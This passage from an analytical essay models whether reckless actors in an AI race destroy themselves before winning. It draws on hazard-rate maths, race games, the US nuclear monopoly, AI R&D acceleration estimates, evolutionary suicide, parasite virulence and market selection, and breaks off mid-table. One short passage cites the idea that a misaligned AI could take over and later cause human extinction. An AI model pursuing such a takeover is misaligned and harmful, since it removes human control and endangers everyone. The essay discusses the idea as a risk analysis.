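Other parts of Amodei's plan are closer to the recommendations drawn from the models. Its principles for legislation include a speed limit and evaluators who work inside companies and have the same kind of access as employees, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These evaluators could shorten the time a company can race unseen. Fudenberg and Koh note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced support for pacing soon after Amodei's September essay. A legal speed limit would resemble Gan's common rule only if it bound every laboratory.

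Lifland thinks a slowdown would also have to bind China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

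## Whether disaster or decisive victory comes first

Rivals race partly because they fear that someone else will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others and end the competition. Reckless actors take time to destroy themselves, and if one wins early, the competition ends before the cautious can outlast it.

### Two competing rates

Suppose a reckless actor destroys itself at a constant hazard rate h and gains a decisive advantage at a constant rate λ. The chance that disaster strikes in a short interval dt at time t, before either event has happened, is h e^(−(h+λ)t) dt. Adding this up over all future time gives the chance that disaster comes first:

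h/(h + λ).

If h is 2% a year and victory takes five years on average, λ is 20% a year, and disaster comes first 9% of the time. If victory takes 50 years on average, disaster comes first 50% of the time. Victory would have to take 450 years on average for disaster to come first 90% of the time.

When there are several reckless actors, all of them must fail before any wins. If five actors face independent risks and each needs 50 years on average to win, the chance of this is one in 32. The chance would rise to one half if each actor needed about 336 years on average to win.

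A cautious actor may also win. If a reckless actor wins at a rate of 4% a year and destroys itself at a rate of 2%, while its cautious rival wins at a rate of 2%, then the reckless actor has a 50% chance of winning, a 25% chance of destroying itself first, and a 25% chance of losing to its rival.

With a constant λ, victory can come at any moment. If victory instead takes a fixed T years, the chance of disaster before then is 1 − e^(−hT), which is somewhat higher. A rising hazard increases the chance of disaster only slightly in a short race but greatly in a long one. In the last column of the table, the hazard starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year.

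| Years to victory (average or fixed) | Constant h and λ | Constant h, fixed finishing line | Rising h, fixed finishing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 20 | 29% | 33% | 55% |
| 50 | 50% | 63% | 97% |

Some dangers depend on how far an actor advances, not on how long it takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls these step hazards. It contrasts them with state hazards, whose risk grows with every month spent at a given level of technology. If victory requires 50 experiments and each carries a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is 39% whether the actor takes five years or fifty.

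Estimates of h can differ greatly. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from a tournament to estimate the danger from advanced biotechnology. The subject experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the forecasts of generalists with good forecasting records did. If λ stays the same, multiplying h by 140 raises the chance that disaster comes first from 1% to 59%.

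### Short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race between two teams that lasts W rounds in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round the teams share a market worth b, and the first to finish receives a much larger prize, B. A safe team pays a cost c each round. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves s times as fast, but it has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

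In a short race the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two safe teams share the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams finish sooner but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − p)sB/(2W). Both teams are therefore better off if both are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, for an expected (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the safe team gets none of it. Safety tends to spread only if it earns more than unsafe behaviour when half of all opponents are safe and half are not. This requires

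p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the extra speed is worth the risk for everyone. At p = 0.6, unsafe behaviour takes over even though an unsafe team is more likely than not to lose everything and all teams would do better if all were safe. With five teams in each race, the first threshold stays the same and the second rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that reaches the prize first.

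The model assumes that if an unsafe team suffers a disaster, the prize disappears and its safe rival gets nothing. This assumption strongly disadvantages the cautious. If the safe team could carry on and collect the prize, the second threshold would fall from 0.78 to 0.54.

In their supplement, Han and colleagues let an unsafe team's disaster also destroy part or all of a safe rival's earnings. Neither threshold changes in short races, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has no chance of the prize and so has little to lose. Sharing the losses would matter more if the safe team could win the prize after its rival's disaster. The threshold of 0.54 would then rise to 0.64 if a disaster cost the safe team half of its winnings, and back to 0.78 if it cost all of them.

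In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no penalty for unsafe teams that get caught, two safe teams each earn 1 per round. Two unsafe teams each earn 2 if they avoid disaster, so safety is better for all only if the chance of disaster, p, exceeds 0.5. But teams that start safe and then copy their opponent's last move do better than unsafe teams once p exceeds 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, teams can therefore be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking.

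That conclusion depends on an odd feature of the equations: a conditionally safe team runs no risk of disaster when it switches to unsafe behaviour. If it ran the same risk as other unsafe teams, its threshold would also be 0.5. In the supplement, the threshold is the same when losses are fully shared, and sharing makes unsafe behaviour more common in long races.

Strategies in this model spread by imitation. Each team compares its average earnings with another team's and is more likely to copy the other team if the other team earns more. Disasters reduce those averages but never remove a team from the population, which stays at 100. If disasters removed teams, 40% of unsafe teams would survive one race at p = 0.6, and about 1% would survive five. Repeated races could then favour safe teams, but a race for a decisive advantage happens only once.

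*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer if a few teams compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Arranging the teams in a regular grid made almost no difference.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its lead did not end the competition. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly also did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

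One reason is that the American arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. It did not expect the attack to force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

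The government also chose not to start a preventive war, although some people wanted it to use the monopoly more aggressively. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. The case therefore shows that a four-year lead does not always produce lasting dominance, but it is weaker evidence about what a more reckless government could have achieved.

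A temporary lead is useful only if the leader can exploit it in time. If turning a monopoly into dominance takes 20 years on average, and the chance of success is constant over time, a four-year monopoly leads to dominance only 18% of the time. The leader also may not know how long its monopoly will last. In July 1949, the month before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

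### How quickly an AI lead could become decisive

Some forecasters think an AI lead could become decisive much faster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that even if several very capable AI systems appear at once, one may eventually dominate the others. Its owner could run copies on all available hardware, and small differences in ability would compound as each system improved itself. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI that programs better than any human.

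Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now estimates that a similar transition would take 18 months at full speed. According to Gan, the group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

A lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability if progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and the AI at the end of the transition does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, given the same computing power. If we also assume that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, a developer would make 29% of its progress in the first 12 months and the other 71% in the last six. When the leader finished, a rival following the same path four months behind would have made 41% of that progress, and one eight months behind 21%.

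A lead in ability doesn't guarantee a decisive advantage, though. A rival could steal the leader's software, much as Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, or use its existing weapons to threaten the leader's data centres.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress is already accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration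 to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

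If every developer doubled its speed, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace. If only one developer doubled its speed, it would gain an extra year of progress on its rivals every year. The difference between the two companies' reports therefore matters for how decisive a lead could become, but the companies measured progress in different ways, and neither measured how much power a lead would give the developer that held it.

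Even a developer that would win quickly can meet disaster first if the hazard is high. The AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months amounts to an average hazard of about 7.7% a month, so disaster would come before victory in three out of four 18-month races. The disaster would also strike rival developers, however cautious they were.

A leader could also use some of its lead to reduce the hazard. Gan assumes that safety research must cut the final model's hazard to about one fifty-seventh of its unprotected level to meet a proposed limit of roughly 1% a month. In the main scenario, this takes at least 17 months if all computing power goes to safety. The regulator in the model allows a year's delay, which is how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader can meet the limit before the deadline by working on safety first and then developing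 at the usual pace. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

### Whether speed can shorten the danger

Defenders of speed can reply that a faster actor spends less time in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make this argument about civilization as a whole. Suppose the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which advances at a speed v(A). The total hazard is then

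∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

Advancing twice as fast halves the hazard accumulated at each level. A dangerous period with a 1% annual hazard carries a 39% risk of catastrophe if it lasts 50 years, and a 22% risk if civilization gets through it in 25. If civilization stopped partway, with the annual hazard still at 1%, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

The first condition is that the hazard eventually falls fast enough, since otherwise catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so the hazard may rise at first and later fall. In their model, if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half, a planner who weighs consumption against safety reduces the hazard enough to make permanent survival possible. Clancy cites some real-world evidence that wealth leads to more spending on safety, such as the growing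 share of research devoted to health, but it is only correlational.

The benefit of speed may be small. In one simulation, where the hazard is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, civilization has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

Protection must also keep up with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2). The first factor is the danger from technology, and the second is the effect of protection, which improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress. If k is 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If faster technological progress raises k to 1.5 without speeding up protection, the chance falls to zero.

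Faster development does not reduce step hazards in the same way. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total risk. If the annual hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard and halves the time, so the total doubles. Speed can still reduce the total if it leads people to take enough extra precautions. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

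The model has a single planner who makes decisions for the whole world, which is a serious problem when applying it to rivals. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* recounts that the researcher Carl Shulman raised this objection to an earlier version. Competing governments may spend too little on safety even if a world government would spend more. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving competing firms more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner on average, but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster.

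The argument supports faster progress in general more than it supports recklessness. An actor that skips precautions to move 1.5 times as fast lowers its total risk before reaching a fixed goal only if its yearly hazard rises by less than 50%. If the hazard doubles, the total risk increases even though the actor reaches the goal sooner.

### Whether the victor is safe

Victory removes one reason for taking risks, since the victor has no rivals left to outpace. After the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, its arsenal grew from about 170 bombs in 1949 to roughly 18,000 in 1960, which suggests that rivalry drove much of the build-up. But production problems also helped keep the arsenal small during the monopoly years.

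The technologies the victor used to win may remain dangerous. If the victor stops developing new ones, it avoids further step hazards, but the state hazard from those it already has continues. Growiec and Prettner point out that a misaligned AI might not cause human extinction as soon as it takes over. Extinction could come later, when the AI learns something new or gains a new ability, or when a risk that had been growing unnoticed leads to disaster.

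A reckless actor that faces a 2% risk of disaster each year and needs five years on average to win has a 91% chance of winning before disaster strikes. If the annual risk stays at 2% after victory, its chance of both winning and lasting another century is 12%. If victory lets it reduce the annual risk to 0.2%, that chance is 74%.

Even if the victor eventually destroys itself, cautious actors may not benefit. Societies that survive under its rule could regain their independence if the collapse is local. But if the victor has already destroyed or absorbed all its rivals, no cautious actor will be left to replace it.

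## Self-destruction and restraint in living populations

Evolutionary biologists are familiar with the problem of a reckless type that replaces all its restrained rivals and then collapses. They have studied it with equations and in bacteria that kill themselves within a day. They have also found conditions under which selection favours restraint, even in viruses.

### Evolutionary suicide

Natural selection favours individuals that leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if the trait that gives them this advantage harms the whole population. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) defines evolutionary suicide as a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist. The ecologist Régis Ferrière was among the first to use the term, in 2000.

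A simple model from Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, shows how this can happen. Consumers share a single food resource, such as a plant that many insects eat. Each consumer inherits a harvesting intensity, s. If N is the density of the resource and C the density of consumers, then

dN/dt = N[aN/(1 + N) − d − qN] − sCN
dC/dt = esCN − (m + kC)C.

The bracket is the resource's birth rate minus its death rate, with a = 18, d = 1 and q = 8. The birth rate falls when the resource is sparse, as might happen if plants were too far apart to pollinate one another. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if it drops below 0.125. Consumers turn food into offspring with efficiency e = 0.9. They die at a basic rate m = 0.1, and crowding raises that rate by k = 6 for each unit of consumer density.

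Now suppose a mutant appears with a higher harvesting intensity, s′. While it is rare, it has almost no effect on the food supply or on crowding, so it lives under the same conditions as everyone else. The other consumers' births and deaths balance, and the mutant's growth rate is therefore

e(s′ − s)N.

This is positive whenever s′ is greater than s, so a greedier mutant always spreads. The table shows where the populations settle after each takeover.

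| Harvesting intensity | Resource density | Consumer density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At first, harder harvesting supports more consumers. Above an intensity of about 3.1, it reduces their number, but mutants that harvest harder still spread because they do better than their neighbours. At 4.283, a sustainable balance between consumers and food is no longer possible. The next mutant to take over eats the food below the density it needs to recover, and both the consumers and the food die out.

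Just before the collapse, the consumers are still at about 60% of their highest density. Gyllenberg, a mathematician at the University of Helsinki, explains that evolutionary suicide happens only in fairly dense populations, and that species that dwindle gradually die out by another mechanism. If the population shrank smoothly to nothing as harvesting increased, the last few consumers would live in an almost untouched environment. A mutant that harvested too heavily to survive even there could not spread, so selection would not drive the population extinct.

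In this example, the shrinking population is some warning of extinction. If crowding has no effect on consumers (k = 0), selection still drives them to extinction, but the warning is increasingly violent swings in their numbers.

No restrained consumers are left to benefit by the time of the collapse. Kaczynski's story of the forest kingdoms has the same structure. Elimination can favour restraint only if restrained individuals survive in a population that the greedy type has not reached.

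Selection does not always lead to this outcome. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that a greedier mutant would stop spreading if harvesting harder also harmed it enough, for example by raising its risk of death. In a model by Hin and de Roos (*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, 2019), predators that specialise too far at one stage of life die out, but those that also eat their own young can persist.

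Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, modelled animals that choose where to breed and found that evolution usually made their populations more stable and caused extinction only under special conditions. Suppose two animals at a site produce ten offspring each, while three produce six each. A third animal that joins a pair has six offspring but cuts the site's total from 20 to 18. If searching for a better site is risky, selection can favour joining, and enough such losses can drive the population extinct.

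One species' adaptation can also harm others. In *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, Nguyen and Vural (2021) show mathematically how coevolution between some species can drive others in the same community extinct, including species that do not interact with them directly. The fossil record contains many extinctions, but it is hard to tell which species died out because of their own adaptations.

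### Bacteria that ruin themselves

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that cooperates when it starves. Many cells gather into a mound, where some become hardy spores and many others die. Cheating strains form more than their share of the spores when mixed with cooperators, but often form few on their own.

In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheaters with cooperative bacteria, put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation and regrowth, and counted both types after each stage. The outcome depended on the cheating strain. Some cheaters became common without much effect on the total population, while others persisted after a severe crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the cooperators survived, as the argument for restraint predicts, but in others both types died out.

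Natural strains can also destroy one another. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) starved nine cooperative strains from widely separated places in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs, each strain harmed the other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to zero.

Such conflicts may be rarer outside the laboratory. Laboratory bacteria usually grow on rich food, but *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports evidence that a spell of poor feeding before starvation can reduce or prevent cheating in *Myxococcus*, which feeds on other microbes. Cooperators can also evolve to suppress cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which long exposure to cheaters led to the evolution of such a strain.

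Bacteria can also destroy themselves without any cheaters. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. The cells turned the sugar into acids, and the pH fell from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. After 24 hours, the researchers found no living cells. When they added ten times as much buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the population survived.

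With an intermediate amount of buffer, dense populations died within a day and sparse ones lived. Because the bacteria poisoned themselves by growing, the researchers could also save them by slowing their growth. Less sugar worked, and so did moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, although larger doses killed them.

To find out how common this is, Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 types of soil bacteria and selected those that changed the acidity most. Of the 21 types for which they report results, five, or about a quarter, died with little buffer but grew with plenty. The share among soil bacteria in general is probably lower. The researchers suspect this behaviour evolved because cells that use sugar faster outgrow their neighbours, but they did not test this by growing fast and slow cells in competition.

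Neighbouring species can prevent the collapse by removing a polluter's waste. In *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria*, a *Bacillus* strain grown alone lowered the pH from 7.0 to 4.1, and almost all of its cells died within two days. When it grew alongside a second species, the pH stayed near 7.9 and the *Bacillus* survived. Similarly, *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms* reports significantly more living *Paenibacillus* cells after 72 hours when another species was present. In such cases, the polluter's recklessness does not eliminate it.

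### Prudent predators

In the 1960s the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators might behave prudently. A prudent predator would mostly take prey that were likely to die soon anyway and spare those that could still produce many offspring, so it could keep feeding on the same population indefinitely.

One objection to the idea that predators evolve restraint is that a predator that spares a young deer leaves it for the next predator. The restrained animal bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with greedier neighbours, which then leave more offspring. In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued more broadly against explaining traits by their benefit to the group, and many evolutionary biologists came to share his doubts.

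Competition between groups can outweigh this disadvantage, but usually not for long. Suppose two islands each have 100 predators, and on each island the greedy ones leave 20% more offspring than the restrained ones. The first island starts with 90 restrained predators and 10 greedy ones. Its prey remain plentiful, so the restrained predators increase to 180 and the greedy ones to 24. The second island starts with 10 restrained predators and 90 greedy ones. It runs short of prey, so the restrained predators fall to 5 and the greedy ones to 54. The restrained predators' share of the population has fallen on each island, but their share across both islands has risen from 50% to 70%.

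If the islands remain separate, greedy individuals keep increasing their share of the population on each one. If their relative advantage stays the same, they are the majority even on the better island after 13 generations. Restraint lasts only if the population keeps dividing into new groups, some of which consist mostly of restrained individuals.

Slobodkin replied in 1974 that prudent predation did not need selection between groups. Selection strongly favours avoiding being eaten in prey that still have many offspring ahead of them, so predators mainly catch the old and the sick. On this account, the predator takes whatever it can get, and its apparent restraint results from the prey's defences.

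### The trade-off between virulence and transmission

A parasite that kills its host also destroys its own means of spreading. The standard theory measures a parasite's success by R₀, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is susceptible:

R₀ = β(α)/(μ + α + γ).

Here α is the parasite's virulence, the extra death rate that infection causes. β(α) is the rate at which an infected host infects others. It depends on virulence because a parasite that multiplies faster usually spreads more easily but does more damage. μ is the host's death rate from other causes, and γ is the rate at which hosts recover. The three rates in the denominator add up to the rate at which infections end.

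For example, let μ be 0.01 a day and γ 0.03 a day, and suppose that β equals the square root of α.

| Virulence, α (per day) | Average length of infection | Share of infected hosts killed by the parasite | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 days | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 days | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | 5 days | 80% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 day | 96% | 0.96 |

The most successful parasite in this example kills half its hosts. Milder ones spread too slowly, and the most lethal one cannot sustain an epidemic because each case causes fewer than one new case on average. The trade-off limits how much harm a parasite does, but a parasite at that limit can still be very harmful. If transmission rose in direct proportion to virulence, there would be no limit.

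R₀ is also the wrong measure early in an epidemic, when speed matters more than the number of infections each host eventually causes. If nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − (μ + α + γ). The strain with α = 0.04 grows by 12% a day, while one with α = 0.25 grows by 21%. If both start with the same number of cases, the more lethal strain has about 15 times as many after 30 days.

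The advantage reverses as uninfected hosts run out. Once the milder strain has reduced the susceptible share of the population to 40%, its own numbers hold steady while the lethal strain's fall by 9% a day. In an earlier experiment with viruses that infect bacteria, Thomas Berngruber and colleagues also found that virulent viruses gained early in an epidemic and milder ones later. Reckless strategies can do very well while resources are plentiful, but their success in that period is a poor guide to how they do afterwards.

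The theory has less direct support than its popularity suggests. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) reports that demonstrations of the trade-off are surprisingly uncommon, partly because few experiments measure the quantities in the formula. Some of its predictions have stronger support. Parasites that pass mainly from parent to offspring need a host that survives and reproduces, and experiments that increase this kind of transmission consistently produce milder parasites.

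### Myxoma in Australian rabbits

The best-known natural test began in 1950, when Australian scientists released myxoma virus to control the country's rabbit population. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits. The released strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected.

Within a few years, milder strains had become more common. The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues collected viruses from the field and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which had no inherited resistance. The most common strains now killed 70% to 95% of these rabbits. Rabbits infected with the original strain usually died in less than two weeks, while those infected with the newer strains lived about 17 to 28 days, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. The mildest strains did not take over, because they produced less virus in the skin, where mosquitoes feed. According to Cressler and colleagues,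 Roy Anderson and Robert May introduced the trade-off theory partly to explain these results.

The rabbits also evolved resistance. At one site, the share of wild rabbits that died from a standard test strain fell from about 90% to about 25% after seven epidemics. A resistant rabbit clears a mild virus quickly, so greater resistance can favour more aggressive strains. In 2017 the virologist Peter Kerr and colleagues reported that viruses collected in the 1990s were highly lethal to laboratory rabbits. Many of the animals died of a sudden collapse that resembled septic shock, with little sign of an immune response.

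The myxoma virus shows that selection can remove the most destructive strains within years. But the surviving strains were still deadly, and the milder ones prevailed only while the rabbits were easy to infect. Better defences among the rabbits changed which strains spread best, and virulence rose again.

### Local spread and restraint

Whether a parasite harms its own descendants can depend as much on where they spread as on how lethal it is. If infection spreads only to neighbours, a virulent parasite soon surrounds itself with dead or infected hosts, leaving its descendants few new ones to infect. In a well-mixed population, its descendants can find new hosts elsewhere.

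In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how migration affects bacteria and phage T4, a virus that kills them. They grew both in a large network of small wells and regularly moved samples between wells. Migrants came only from neighbouring wells in one treatment and from anywhere in the network in the other. Under local migration, the dominant viruses were strains the researchers called prudent, which produced more virus when alone but lost to greedier strains in the same well. The greedier strains took over when migration was unrestricted. Both treatments started with the same bacteria and virus, so the pattern of migration alone determined which strains prevailed.

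*Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (Berngruber, Lion and Gandon, 2015) reports a similar test with phage λ, a virus that can either kill a bacterium or lie dormant inside it and pass to its offspring. The normal virus kills about 40% of the cells it newly infects, while a virulent mutant kills 96%. The researchers put equal numbers of cells carrying each virus onto a film of uninfected bacteria, then disturbed the film to different degrees. They moved the viruses to a fresh film every day for three days, with six replicates of each treatment.

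On undisturbed films, the mutant's competitive fitness fell about a hundredfold after the first day. When the researchers mixed the film thoroughly in liquid, its fitness rose about fivefold, so mixing made a difference of about 500-fold. The normal virus has an advantage on an undisturbed film because a dormant infection protects the host cell and its offspring against a second virus. This lets the normal virus fill its neighbourhood with living bacteria that the mutant has trouble infecting. Mixing helps the mutant reach uninfected cells farther away.

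However, local spread does not always favour restraint. Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, began with a model in which hosts recover and can immediately catch the disease again, and no host dies. Infecting only neighbours made no difference to how heavily parasites evolved to exploit their hosts. Restraint evolved when hosts died and left empty places, because the damage a virulent strain did to its surroundings then lasted long enough to limit its own spread. When births and deaths were rare, as in many human diseases, restraint required long-lasting immunity.

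Virulence can also peak at an intermediate level of long-distance spread. In some of Lion and Boots's calculations, parasites that mostly infect neighbours but sometimes reach distant hosts evolve to be more virulent than parasites in a fully mixed population.

Buendía, Muñoz and Manrubia (2018), in *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution*, also found that the movement of hosts often destroys the spatial patterns that hold pathogens back, so the pathogens evolve as if the population were well mixed. Dividing the hosts among many partly separate populations can restore the patterns, because pathogens keep dying out in populations without them. They cite an experiment in which a virus became less infectious when its hosts, insect larvae, could move less freely, which fits the general prediction.

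### When collapse rescues cooperation

A collapse can create the separate groups that restraint needs. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered a strain of *Escherichia coli* that releases a signalling molecule. The molecule switches on a gene that helps nearby bacteria tolerate the antibiotic gentamicin. Cheaters respond to the molecule without using resources to produce it.

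The researchers spread bacteria over many wells, let them grow and then added the antibiotic. Populations with more cheaters had less of the molecule and suffered heavier losses. The researchers then followed two populations that had started with 20% cooperators, one given a medium dose and the other a strong dose. So few cells survived the strong dose that when the researchers spread them over new wells, many of the occupied wells contained only cooperators. These wells withstood a second dose much better than wells with only cheaters. When the researchers combined the results, the share of cooperators had typically risen and the population had recovered.

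A severe collapse helped more because it left smaller groups, which are more likely to contain only cooperators by chance. If 20% of the survivors are cooperators, a group that starts with one cell has a 20% chance of containing only cooperators. With two cells the chance is 4%, and with ten it is about one in ten million. A mild collapse leaves larger groups, which nearly always include cheaters.

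The rescue is temporary. In the computer model behind the experiment, new cheaters arise by mutation, spread through the recovered population and cause another collapse, and the cycle repeats. The mechanism also requires some individuals to survive each crash and fresh wells for them to grow in, which the researchers supplied in the experiment.

### Differences between microbes and technological actors

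The strongest cases of restraint involve many separate populations and very fast turnover. A *Paenibacillus* population can destroy itself in a day, and with phage λ it was clear within a day which strain did better. Waring and colleagues use an estimate that nations last about 250 years, so ten rounds of replacement among them would take 2,500 years. There may also be too few great powers for such selection to be reliable.

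One result from the study of virulence does carry over to actors that hold territory, if survivors can settle the places that others leave empty. Just as the most successful parasite is the one with the highest R₀, the winning type of actor is the one that founds the most communities over its lifetime. Suppose cautious actors found new communities at 2.5% a year when every site around them is empty, and perish at 1% a year, while reckless actors found them at 4% and perish at 2%. While most sites are empty, the reckless spread faster, by 2% a year against 1.5%. But the cautious eventually fill 60% of the sites. With only 40% left empty, a small reckless group founds new communities at 1.6% a year and still loses 2%, so it shrinks by 0.4% a year.

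This works only if actors cannot take occupied sites. The reckless group's deficit is so small that one conquest per reckless actor every 250 years would cancel it. Phage λ protects the cells it occupies against the virulent mutant, and a cautious state would need a comparable defence. Without one, it could lose its territory long before its reckless neighbour destroyed itself.

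## Whether markets eliminate reckless traders and firms

In a financial market, wealth changes hands through voluntary trades rather than by force, and traders who misjudge risks tend to lose money to those who judge them better. Economists have worked out when these losses drive a trader out of the market and how long that takes.

### The market selection hypothesis

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that businesses which happen to behave like well-informed profit maximisers will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources and can continue only with outside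 money. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximise profits even if no manager does the calculation. Other writers extended the argument to investors in the market selection hypothesis, which predicts that good forecasters will accumulate wealth until prices reflect their forecasts.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved a result for complete markets, in which people can trade every risk. If the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Attitudes to risk make no difference, so a bold trader and a timid one can both survive if they are equally patient and their beliefs are equally accurate.

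### What a wrong belief costs

A two-trader example adapted from *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows how the losses build up. In it, each year has a 10% chance of a crash. One security pays out after a crash year and another after a calm year. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of their wealth every year and divides the rest between the two securities in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is, which is the form the Kelly rule takes in this market. An accurate trader puts 10% of the invested money into the crash security, while a reckless one, who thinks the chance of a crash is only 2%, puts in 2%.

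Both pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare them. In a calm year, the ratio of the reckless trader's wealth to the accurate trader's rises by a factor of 0.98/0.90, or 1.089. In a crash year, it falls by a factor of five. The average yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.9 ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.1 ln(0.02/0.10) = −0.084.

This loss, 0.084, is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the reckless trader's beliefs, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth. The table gives the loss for other beliefs.

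| Believed chance of a crash | Wealth relative to an accurate trader, calm year | Same, crash year | Relative entropy | Typical time for the ratio to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
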